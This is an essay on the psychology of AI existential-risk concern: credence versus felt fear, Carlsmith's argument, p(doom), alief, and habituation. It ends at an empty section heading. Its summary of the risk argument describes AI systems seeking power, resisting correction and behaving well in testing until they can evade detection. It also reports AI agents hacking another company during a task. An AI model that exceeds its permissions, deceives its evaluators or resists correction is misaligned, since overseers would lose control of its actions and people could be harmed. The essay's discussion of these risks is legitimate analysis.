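# Why concern about AI existential risk is hard to sustain, and whether the feeling tracks the evidence

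## What counts as concern about AI existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off. People have debated it since the 1990s, at first mostly on online forums. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who laid the foundations of modern AI, now warn of it. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the subject returned to general news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its competitor OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who works on making AI systems act in line with human values, then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

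Many people who hear such a claim, including some who accept it, do not feel afraid, or feel afraid only for a while. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* says that fear often arrives only after long thought, and that people can consider the danger rationally without feeling it. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, treats the missing fear as an obstacle. It may sometimes be one, but people can also stop worrying because they looked hard at the argument and found it weaker than they had supposed. Telling the two cases apart requires being clear about what the danger is and what exactly has faded.

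### Existential risk

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Permanence distinguishes these risks from other disasters. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years, as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

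Lost potential is harder to define than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the candidate definitions and judged that the notion of existential catastrophe is still not completely clear. One open question is whether to count a loss of potential or a loss of expected value (the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability). Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, described a problem with each in a footnote. If potential means the best future still open to us, a world under a permanent dictatorship may keep its potential, since the dictators could in principle choose to rule well. If the measure is expected value, merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe.

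The term "AI existential risk" is vague enough that two people can worry about it and have quite different events in mind. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation long known for its pessimism, means "literally everyone on the planet dying", as he put it in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. A commenter on the forum post *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* finds that hard to picture even if AI does take over, and asks why the result would be smouldering ruins rather than continued activity that humans no longer guide. A working definition broad enough for both is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

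### The argument in five steps

In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Carlsmith broke the usual case for worry into separate premises, which are roughly as follows.

1. Developers will become able to build systems that outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion, and that make plans from an accurate picture of the world.
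2. Companies and governments will have strong reasons to build and use these systems, partly because they are so useful and partly because anyone who holds back may lose to a rival.
3. Giving a system the goals its makers intend will be much harder than building one that merely looks good enough to release, so some systems will go into use with goals that differ from ours.
4. Such systems will seek power and resist correction, because money, computing capacity and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal.
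5. People will fail to contain some of this, and humanity as a whole will permanently lose control of its future.

The fourth step separates this danger from an ordinary industrial accident. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist being cleaned up. A capable system with the wrong goals would work against people trying to correct it. It might also behave well until it could misbehave without being caught. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates the premises as shorter claims, therefore lists a separate precondition, that some systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. A system that knows this could pass every test and still be dangerous.

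In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running inside OpenAI hacked into another company while trying to solve a problem. This is evidence that AI systems will pursue goals in ways their makers did not want. It is much weaker evidence that people cannot regain control, because, as the L.A. Times reported, OpenAI promised stricter monitoring and temporarily paused the training of a powerful model.

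### Credence and p(doom)

People usually express how likely they think an AI existential catastrophe is as a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim is as confident of it as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. A person can have a credence without a record of past cases, which matters here because there is no set of earlier civilisations that built such AI systems and whose fates we could count. A credence can still be well or badly founded.

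Carlsmith attached a credence to each premise, in each case supposing the earlier ones true. He gave 65% to the systems being feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. He then gave 65% to some of the unsafe ones seeking power on a scale that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage, 40% to this growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and 95% to that outcome deserving the name of existential catastrophe. Because each figure assumes the ones before it, they multiply:

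0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

So about 5% by 2070. A year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

His two lowest figures, both 40%, are for the claims that safe systems are much harder to build and that failures will grow until nobody can stop them. Much of the wider dispute seems to be about the same two claims. Someone who accepted his other numbers would end up with a total near 21% if they put both claims at 80%, or near 0.3% if they put both at 10%.

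Critics in recent press coverage most openly doubt that serious damage would grow into total loss. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Optimists add that even a very capable system would need people to build and run things in the physical world, and that societies usually fix problems as they appear. Carlsmith takes this seriously. He expects warning incidents and thinks the world might respond effectively after one. But he worries that competition would keep risky systems in use anyway, and that rapid progress would leave little time to learn from failures.

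P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It began as shorthand among AI researchers and members of an online community devoted to careful reasoning, and spread widely in 2023. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right that nobody has measured it. Hinton, in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), called a 10% chance within a decade not unreasonable but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Carlsmith reasonably replies that a rough number is still more informative than a phrase like "significant risk" and makes it easier to find where two people disagree. He also admits that his own number moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and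 which considerations he had in mind that day.

A more practical complaint is that people quote these numbers without the outcome, date and assumptions behind them, and a p(doom) without those carries very little information. Hubinger wrote about the next decade, which runs to 2036, but Shendruk paraphrased him as predicting a danger by 2030, which is a far more extreme claim. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, gave roughly 20% to an AI takeover and nearly 50% to humanity somehow irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and people have used both numbers as his p(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found that the median expert's probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. It defined "catastrophe" as AI killing more than a tenth of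 humanity, which falls well short of extinction. Hinton has said that his own impression is above 50%, but that he settles on 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account.

### The five parts of concern

People use "concern" to mean credence, but also felt fear, attention, priority and action. Felt fear is the emotional response to the danger, such as dread, a tight chest or a bad night. Attention is how often and for how long the danger is on a person's mind. Priority is the rank they give it against other things they value, as when they divide up a donation or choose a career. Action is what they do about it. This is a working division, not a scale that psychologists have validated, but it is easy to find real people who have some of these parts without the others.

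*In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* describes a respected professional who worked in the field and accepted the arguments, but was not moved by them in the way that poverty or animal suffering moved them. A commenter under the same post switched from climate work to AI because of a terrible, persistent feeling about humanity going to pieces. Another commenter thinks that by default AI will not share humanity's aims and may destroy it, but works on animal welfare because they doubt that a future run on current human values would be much better for animals or digital minds. This commenter gives AI risk low priority because of their values, not because of numbness or denial.

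People who agree about the danger can act in opposite ways. Coxon left, while Hubinger, who wrote that Coxon was correct, stayed in his job. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026), Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, though it does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe.

Two invented people, Anna and Ben, illustrate the whole pattern. Anna's credence that humans will permanently lose control to AI by 2070 is 2%, and Ben's is 20%. Anna lies awake over it and spends an hour or more a day reading every new story about AI. Apart from reading, she does nothing about it, and she donates to a malaria charity because she cannot see what her money would change about AI. Ben sleeps well and thinks about AI perhaps twice a year. When asked which problems governments should spend more on, he puts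 this one near the top. Three years ago he set up a monthly payment to a group that does safety research, and he has since more or less forgotten the payment.

Whether Anna or Ben is more concerned depends on the measure, and there is no further fact about who is "really" concerned that would settle it. Anna would report more worry in a survey, but Ben would give a probability ten times as high. Anyone who looked at their bank statements would also conclude that Ben is more concerned.

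Neither Anna nor Ben has obviously gone wrong. Anna's 2% is smaller than her chance of dying from an ordinary illness before 2070, a risk she may well live with calmly. But PauseAI recommends multiplying the probability by the number of lives, and 2% of eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths. Compared with that, a few bad nights don't seem excessive. Ben may be calm because he hasn't taken in what he believes, or just because he is the kind of person who stays calm once he has decided what to do and done it.

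The distinction matters most when something changes. Suppose that after a year Anna's fear has faded and she can sleep again, but she still estimates the risk at 2%. Whether she has lost anything depends on whether the fear was helping her or anyone else. Suppose that Ben reads a strong rebuttal and lowers his estimate to 3%, while his monthly payment continues because he never thinks about it. The part of his concern that responds most directly to evidence has weakened, but an observer would see no difference.

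### Is it a low-probability risk?

Writers often group AI with asteroid strikes as a danger with a low probability and very high stakes, which fits only some informed estimates. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the probability below 0.01%, less than that of an asteroid wiping us out. Hubinger puts it at over 10% within ten years, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to start the discussion, puts it at more than 95%. Soares told Scripps News that extinction is the most likely outcome. Bengio has compared the present course to Russian roulette, which carries a 17% chance of death with one bullet in six chambers.

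It would be convenient if the spread simply separated the informed from the uninformed. It doesn't appear to. The 2023 project described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* brought together eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants who disagreed strongly about the probability of catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, and two specialists. Ignorance of forecasting cannot explain their doubts, any more than ignorance of the technology can explain Hubinger's alarm. (Social sorting may explain some of it on both sides. Carlsmith warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with are people who already worry about it, and that this probably colours his judgement.)

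The same belief can also sound negligible or grave depending on the period a speaker picks. If the risk is spread evenly, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, and a 5% risk between 2021 and 2070 is about 0.1% a year.

So "low-probability, high-stakes" describes only one position in the dispute, which matters for the psychology as well as the policy. The odd way people handle tiny probabilities may help explain the reaction of someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand, but it cannot explain why Ben, who puts it at one in five, seldom thinks about it.

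Separating concern into parts raises two questions. The first is why the parts don't always occur together, when it would seem natural for a person who believes in a grave danger to fear it, think about it and act on it. The second is which parts should change when the evidence changes. Credence clearly should, but action also depends on what a person can usefully do; someone who has fitted a smoke alarm need not do more each time they read about a fire. Attention is similar, since Ben's monthly payment works just as well while he thinks about other things. Felt fear is the hardest case, because a feeling can be out of proportion to a danger, which suggests that some amount would be in proportion, but it is not obvious how much fear a 2% chance of the end of the world should produce, or for how many years.

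## Why people can believe in a danger and not feel it

Psychologists have found that fear has causes other than the belief that something is dangerous, and that some of them have very little to do with how likely or how bad an outcome is. Ben, who puts the chance of permanently losing control to AI at 20%, may therefore sleep better than Anna, who puts it at 2%.

### Fear and judgement respond to different things

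Economists traditionally assume that a person facing a risky choice estimates how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, then combines the estimates and acts on the result. On this view, any feelings are a by-product. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) proposed instead that people both assess a risk and feel something about it. Under this risk-as-feelings hypothesis, the assessment and the feeling influence each other but have different causes, and when they conflict, the feeling often decides what the person does.

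People judge a danger mostly by its probability and severity, but their fear of it depends heavily on how easily they can picture the outcome. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes". A policy that covers all causes also covers terrorism, so it can't be worth less, but the phrase "all possible causes" doesn't bring anything frightening to mind. Flood insurance is hard to sell even at heavily subsidised prices, but people become much more likely to buy it once they have been through a flood or know someone who has.

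People also tend to fear a danger less when it is further off in time. In 1976 the psychologist Monat threatened volunteers with an electric shock in 1, 3 or 12 minutes. Those with longer to wait had lower heart rates and reported less anxiety. Ned Welch, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, later offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of a class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the day came, six of the nine backed out, and nobody who had refused changed their mind. Nine is a small group, but telling the joke was presumably no more embarrassing than it would have been a week earlier.

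Evolution also seems to have prepared people to fear some things more readily than others. We quickly learn to fear snakes and enclosed spaces, and heights frighten us even behind a good railing. We feel much less fear of cars, guns and cigarettes, although we know they kill people.

All this fits fear of flying well. An aircraft cabin is enclosed and very high up, the flight is today, and almost anyone can picture a crash. Accident statistics don't change any of this, and people with such fears typically know there is little to be afraid of but are afraid anyway. Someone who accepts the case for AI risk and feels nothing is in the opposite position. The danger has no date, nobody has lived through it, nothing in our evolutionary past resembles it, and it is hard to picture.

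However, with so many causes to choose from and no measurements, one could explain almost any amount of fear after the fact. Some people do lie awake over AI, even though the danger is just as undated and unfamiliar to them. This may be partly because they imagine things more vividly. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which vivid imaginers salivated more when they thought about their favourite food. If this is right, vivid imaginers should be more frightened of AI than other people who give the same probability of catastrophe, which a researcher could check fairly easily.

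An experiment by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues suggests that people who don't feel fear sometimes fail to act sensibly. Players drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but carried occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, understood the game and wanted to win, but after a loss they returned to the risky decks sooner than healthy players did, and they often went bankrupt. Healthy players began to sweat slightly just before they drew from a risky deck, but the patients didn't. Apparently the patients knew the deck was dangerous but felt nothing about it.

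Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the brain damage may have harmed the patients' decisions in some other way, and that the experimenters designed the game so that caution earned more money. If the risky decks had paid better on average, the fearless patients would have done better than everyone else. So a lack of fear is a handicap only where fear would have led to better decisions, and people disagree about whether it would for AI.

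### Belief and alief

The philosopher Tamar Gendler (2007) takes a different approach to the same conflict in *Alief and Belief*. She begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim, with a drop of thousands of feet below. Visitors believe the glass will hold, or they would not step onto it, yet some cling to the side. Gendler attributes their reaction to an "alief", a cluster of associations in which a representation (a long way down), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (get back) come together automatically. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts triggers it, whether or not the person accepts that the danger is real.

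An experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues shows most clearly how little it matters that people accept a fact. People watched an experimenter pour ordinary sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were then reluctant to drink from the cup sweetened with the "not poison" sugar, although they had no doubt that it was sugar. In Gendler's account, the word "cyanide" set off the alief, and the "not" in front of it did little to stop it.

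Gendler's account easily explains the phobic flyer, who believes the plane is safe but alieves that he is trapped and about to fall. The unmoved reader is harder to explain, because nearly all of her examples involve an unwanted alief and this reader lacks a fitting one. Her account still suggests an explanation. She holds that aliefs grow out of patterns of association laid down by our own experiences or our ancestors', and that we cannot form them at will. A reader who is persuaded by a long argument about AI while sitting in a chair with a cup of coffee acquires a belief, but may not acquire the matching alief, because nothing around them is associated with danger.

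Gendler also borrows a story from David Hume about the Athenians. Themistocles told them he had a very useful plan that he had to keep secret, so they sent the trusted Aristides to hear it. Themistocles wanted to burn the fleet of the other Greek states, which would have made Athens dominant at sea. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the Athenians voted the plan down. Hume thought they would have found it far more tempting had they known the details, because an advantage described only in general terms has a weak hold on the imagination. An AI catastrophe described only as "permanent loss of control" has a similarly weak hold.

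Some of Gendler's other evidence is now in doubt. She relied partly on experiments in which a few suggestive words changed people's behaviour without their noticing. In the best known, students walked more slowly to the elevator after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age, but other psychologists have since struggled to reproduce the result. The Skywalk and sugar examples do not depend on that research. Philosophers also disagree about how much alief explains. Miri Albahari (2014), for example, accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler supposed.

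A simpler explanation is that readers who say they are convinced of the danger but feel nothing aren't actually convinced. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) considers people who sincerely affirm that all races are intellectually equal but often act as if they thought otherwise. He argues that it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't, because what they judge when they think about the question differs from how they are disposed to behave the rest of the time. The same could be true of someone who tells a friend that the risk from AI is 10%.

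Gendler discusses raising the stakes as a way to tell the cases apart. The philosopher H. H. Price described a man who goes out of his way to avoid walking under ladders but walks under one without qualms when he is about to miss a train. Price called this a half-belief, which a person drops when the stakes are high enough. Gendler replies that her cases are different. If her child were in danger on the far side of a glass bridge, she would cross because she believes the bridge is safe, but she would still shudder on the way.

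Applied to AI, the test is whether someone acts on their stated credence when doing so requires a sacrifice. Ben has made a monthly payment for three years because of his, and Coxon gave up his job. Many people have had no such occasion, and a person who does nothing may think that nothing they could do would help, so the test needs a choice where the credence would clearly make a difference, such as a loan. Suppose someone puts 20% on human extinction before 2040. Ignoring ordinary interest, they should be willing to take $100 now and promise to repay up to $125 in 2040, because they think there is a 20% chance that nobody will be there to collect, and 80% of $125 is $100. Someone who claims to be at 20% and finds the offer absurd may have only a half-belief, in which case their calm needs no special explanation.

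### Reading about a danger and living with a chatbot

How people learn about a risk also affects how much weight they give it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a series of choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons. Each press showed one possible outcome, and they could press as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for money.

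In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who had read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned the odds by pressing buttons. The gap averaged 36 percentage points across the six problems, and it was always in the direction expected if people give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. People who read the odds tended to give rare events too much weight.

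The simplest explanation for the difference is that people stop sampling too soon. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times in all, or about seven times each. Someone who presses a button seven times has about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing an outcome that has a 10% probability. On average, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Some critics concluded that this fully explains the difference, and that the students had not neglected the rare event but had seen too little of it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people underweight rare events more than this sampling error can explain. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, reviewed more than a decade of such research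 and confirmed that choices from description and from experience differ systematically.

For AI, sampling error alone would be enough to separate belief from feeling. Nobody has experienced an existential AI catastrophe, and nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone, but hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot to rewrite an email. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column for the news site Axios, describes the contrast through two typical people. A mid-career manager uses AI as a search engine and to polish presentations, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and doesn't see what the fuss is about. A data scientist at Anthropic watches new models improve all day, is often "mesmerized, even spooked", and spends evenings and weekends discussing with similar people whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity.

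The manager and the data scientist are sketches in an opinion column, so they illustrate the explanation but do not test it. Still, the manager's experience feels like evidence, and we can estimate how much it proves. Suppose the manager has used chatbots 1,000 times and nothing terrible has happened. If each use carried a 3 in 1,000 risk of disaster, the chance of seeing no disasters would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A thousand harmless sessions therefore make a higher risk per use unlikely, but they provide almost no evidence about smaller risks.

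A more serious problem is that the worry concerns other systems. In the experiment a button kept the same odds however often a student pressed it. The argument for AI risk is about future systems that can plan, acquire resources and resist correction, and pressing today's button tells us only a little about those. (It does tell us something. If today's models were constantly trying to deceive the people who use them, everyone would count that as bad news, so their good behaviour has to count as at least slightly good news.)

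The data scientist has no experience of the catastrophe either. The job does provide experience of rapid progress, including, as VandeHei and Allen point out, with models that the public will not see for weeks. Outsiders lack this information, but it bears mainly on how capable AI will become, and much less on whether people will keep control of it. The evenings with like-minded colleagues provide no further evidence, though they probably make the data scientist more afraid.

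Most people both read about the danger and use the product. In the experiments, reading about a rare event led people to overweight it, but using the product would lead them to underweight it. Someone might spend ten minutes reading an alarming article, then spend the rest of the week asking a chatbot about spreadsheets.

### Why numbers have so little effect

Even when people do feel afraid, their fear tends to bear little relation to the size of the risk. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid different chances of losing $20 or of getting a brief but painful electric shock. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which follows the odds reasonably well. But they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock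 and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance, so the price rose by less than half while the probability rose 99-fold.

Volunteers waiting for a possible electric shock show more physical arousal when they expect a stronger one, but the probability of the shock makes no difference unless it is zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear may respond to the mere possibility of harm. The mental picture of a shock is the same whether its chance is 1% or 99%.

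By itself, this insensitivity predicts too much fear as easily as too little, though it is often cited to explain why people don't worry enough about catastrophes. If the thought of an AI catastrophe frightens someone at all, it should frighten them about as much whether the probability is 2% or 20%. Anna's bad nights are therefore unsurprising. Ben's calm needs a further explanation. Most likely, he forms no mental picture of the catastrophe, so he feels as he would about a danger that had no chance of happening.

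Viscusi and Magat (1987) found that people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5, although the second cut prevents twice as many poisonings. Nobody expects to bring AI risk to zero, so people who work or donate to reduce it can expect only the less satisfying kind of reduction. With eight billion people alive, cutting the probability of extinction from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation, as many as cutting it from 1% to zero, yet it sounds like almost nothing.

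The period over which people consider a risk also makes a large difference. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) noted in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that a car trip in the United States ended in a death about once in 3.5 million trips, a risk that hardly seems worth buckling a belt for. But over the 40,000 trips a person might make in a lifetime of driving, the chance of dying is a little over 1%. People who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip.

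The same sum for AI gives a more striking result. Suppose that the risk of an existential catastrophe is 1% a year and stays constant. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and the chance of getting through thirty years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.74 = 0.26

If it stayed constant, a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would compound to about 26% over 30 years. Most people would find it easy to ignore a 1% chance this year but hard to ignore a one-in-four chance over 30 years. Nobody knows whether the yearly risk from AI would stay constant. It might rise as systems become more capable, or fall as people learn to control them.

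People's feelings also respond weakly to how many would suffer. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The usual explanation is that people imagine a single oil-soaked bird, and their offer reflects how they feel about that bird. The result may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the questionnaires also described each number as a small share of the bird population, at most about 2%, and some people may have responded to the share. Even so, saving a hundred times as many birds should be worth more than an extra $8.

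Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked about 2,500 British and American participants to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not think it uniquely bad, in that they saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. Someone who thinks only about the people who die will naturally agree, since near-extinction already includes most of the deaths, but someone who also counts everyone who might have lived later will not.

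That could be a considered moral view, and some philosophers hold it. But more participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences, and more still when the future humanity would lose was a very good one. So at least some people had overlooked future generations rather than rejected their value, probably because the deaths were much easier to imagine.

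### A danger that is hard to picture

Carlsmith has given one of the most careful accounts of having the belief without the fear. He first heard of AI risk in 2013, and laughed. Later he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, talked to people in the field and came to take the argument seriously, but, as he recalled in an essay ten years later, it did not feel real. He could imagine the charred cities and poisoned ash of a nuclear war, or the sores and body bags of a pandemic. When he thought about AI, he imagined microscopic robots, and he wasn't good at imagining those. He once asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where he worked for a time, how to picture AI killing everyone, and the person said "whirling knives". He also remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was meant to think that computers would one day cover it.

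Carlsmith understood the concepts but felt no visceral worry. Some people he met in the field were badly frightened or depressed, but many felt as he did, and he doubts that they were protecting themselves, at least consciously. They had accepted an argument and still expected life to go on as normal. For him, terms such as "singularity" belonged to a certain kind of conversation and had no connection to the dirty car outside his window, so in Gendler's vocabulary they triggered aliefs about seminars.

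His feelings eventually changed, mostly in response to things he had already expected. He had thought for years that language models would improve quickly, but he was still shaken when he tried the latest ones in 2023. That spring he also read about an experiment in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a small simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party, and he became more inclined to think that we live in a simulation. A friend had told him a few months earlier that such characters were coming, and he had not doubted it. He regards these late reactions as a mistake, because if we can foresee that something will worry us, we should usually be worried already.

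Jacob Coxon ran into this difficulty in an interview after he resigned from Anthropic. Natalie Kitroeff of the *New York Times* podcast *The Daily* asked him how exactly AI could wipe out humanity. According to Ethan Zuckerman, a media and internet scholar who wrote about the interview, Coxon conceded that the concrete scenario was "actually a tough question", then suggested that a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could hack into a military drone and have it fly around killing people. His more general point was that AI systems do things for reasons people don't understand, and that this could end very badly in a highly automated world.

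Zuckerman was unimpressed, pointing out that the scenario depends on a government somehow making armed drones accessible over the public internet. He finds it much easier to describe how AI could produce a lasting dystopia. In his account, news organisations lose their income and block AI companies from using their work, the models learn from worse sources instead, and whoever controls what the models learn gains power over what voters believe. He can support this with things that have already happened, such as an audit in which 39% of ChatGPT's advice about a vote in Quebec came from an amateur's website full of errors.

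That is a real advantage of his story, since each part of it that already exists is a part nobody has to speculate about. It also makes the story easier to imagine, which is a different thing. We can picture a bad website because we have all seen one. (Zuckerman's dystopia might itself count as an existential catastrophe, since he thinks that governments of this kind could keep people unfree forever.)

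### Does a missing picture count against the argument?

Someone who can't picture an AI catastrophe may be failing to imagine a real danger, or the danger may not be real. Carlsmith once leaned towards the second explanation, and thought that if his feelings didn't follow an argument, he should perhaps trust the argument less. He still advises people to be wary of anyone who encourages them to ignore their gut, but he now gives his own calm less weight, because people also stay calm about dangers that are certainly real. Young men who would have agreed, if asked, that the trenches would be horrible have gone cheerfully to war. Everyone knows that they will die, yet people who learn that they have months to live often react as if they had found out something new. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who compares calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

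A demand for a concrete scenario is also hard to meet, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true. "Someone will burgle this house in the next ten years" is more probable than "someone will come in through the kitchen window one Thursday and take the silver", but only the second is easy to picture. Anyone in Coxon's position has to choose between a general claim that doesn't move listeners and a specific one that they can reasonably call far-fetched.

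People who worry about AI often point out that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. The beginner can be sure because grandmasters have a long record of beating beginners, but we have no such record of AI systems taking control from people. The comparison will therefore persuade people who already think a more capable system could win a contest for control, but it gives others little reason to think so.

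A feeling is evidence about a danger only to the extent that it would be different if the danger weren't real. When a vet with twenty years' experience feels uneasy about a dog, she has probably noticed something, because that unease has tended to come before a bite. Nobody has had that kind of experience with danger from AI. Most people will feel calm about it if the danger is imaginary, but also if it is real and still some years away, for the same reasons they feel calm about other distant and unfamiliar dangers. Their calm is therefore very weak evidence either way. The same is true of dread, so Anna should not treat her bad nights as a reason to raise her 2%.

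Carlsmith's story shows that his feelings lagged behind his beliefs, but most of his examples come from a period when the news was making him more worried. He acknowledges that feelings can also mislead people when a danger seems close, as when someone with a phobia of flying boards a plane and suddenly thinks a crash is much more likely. He also notes that some achievements that sounded alarming in advance, such as computers beating people at chess, turned out to mean less than many had thought. A person whose feelings catch up with their beliefs becomes more consistent, but the beliefs may still be wrong.

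Being able to picture a danger makes people fear it, but only an understanding of how it could cause harm should affect how likely they think that harm is. Radon is a colourless gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and its radioactivity damages people's lungs and can cause cancer. Scientists understand how it does this and have measured how much harm it does, but it offers almost nothing to picture, and the public has never feared it much. People can also be frightened by a picture of something they know is harmless. Gendler discusses a cinema-goer called Charles who shrieks as a green slime oozes towards the camera, although he knows that it cannot leave the screen.

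Coxon's answer gave listeners something to picture, a hacked drone that certainly could kill people, but no mechanism by which everyone would die. A listener who noticed that gap had a fair objection. But the objection applies to one answer from a junior employee who, according to VandeHei and Allen, had been at Anthropic for four months, and it cannot settle whether other people have a better one. Critics who say that nobody does are making a serious argument, and they would be making it even if AI catastrophes were as easy to imagine as floods.

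Readers who feel nothing can test their reaction by writing down, step by step, how the catastrophe would happen. They may get stuck because a system could acquire money or machinery in several ways and they can't decide which to describe. In that case, they lack only a mental picture of the danger. If they get stuck because none of the ways seems to work, they have a reason to lower their credence, and their calm was appropriate, even if they were calm only by luck.

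## How worry fades while the danger remains

Some people become frightened when they first take the case for AI risk seriously, then notice a few months later that the fear has gone. They may have found a weakness in the argument, but fear can also fade when neither the danger nor their estimate of it has changed. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from older dangers, such as floods, hurricanes and nuclear weapons.

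### Fear responds to change

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus that has no consequences. Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway line may wake at every night train in the first week and sleep through all of them by the second month. A smoke alarm no louder than the train would still wake them, so their hearing hasn't changed, and after a long holiday the trains may bother them again for a night or two. Nearly every kind of animal habituates, and it usually serves them well, because a bird that fled from every rustling leaf would have little time to eat.

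Habituation causes trouble when the stimulus stays the same and the danger is real. Imagine a town below an old dam that has a 1% chance of bursting each year. The residents are in as much danger in the tenth year as in the first, but the dam looks the same every morning, so their fear fades. News that the risk had doubled would alarm them, at least until they got used to the new figure. They would learn very little about the risk from ten years without a burst, because the dam would probably have held that long even if the yearly risk were 2%.

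Most people hear about AI risk through a series of warnings. An expert gives a percentage, the news covers it for a day or two, and nothing visible follows. If fear fades through habituation, someone who reads every new story about AI should stop being afraid sooner than someone who reads one a year. But psychologists have also found that repeating a very intense stimulus can strengthen the response, an effect they call sensitisation, so reading alarming stories for an hour every day could make someone more afraid.

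### A moving idea of normal

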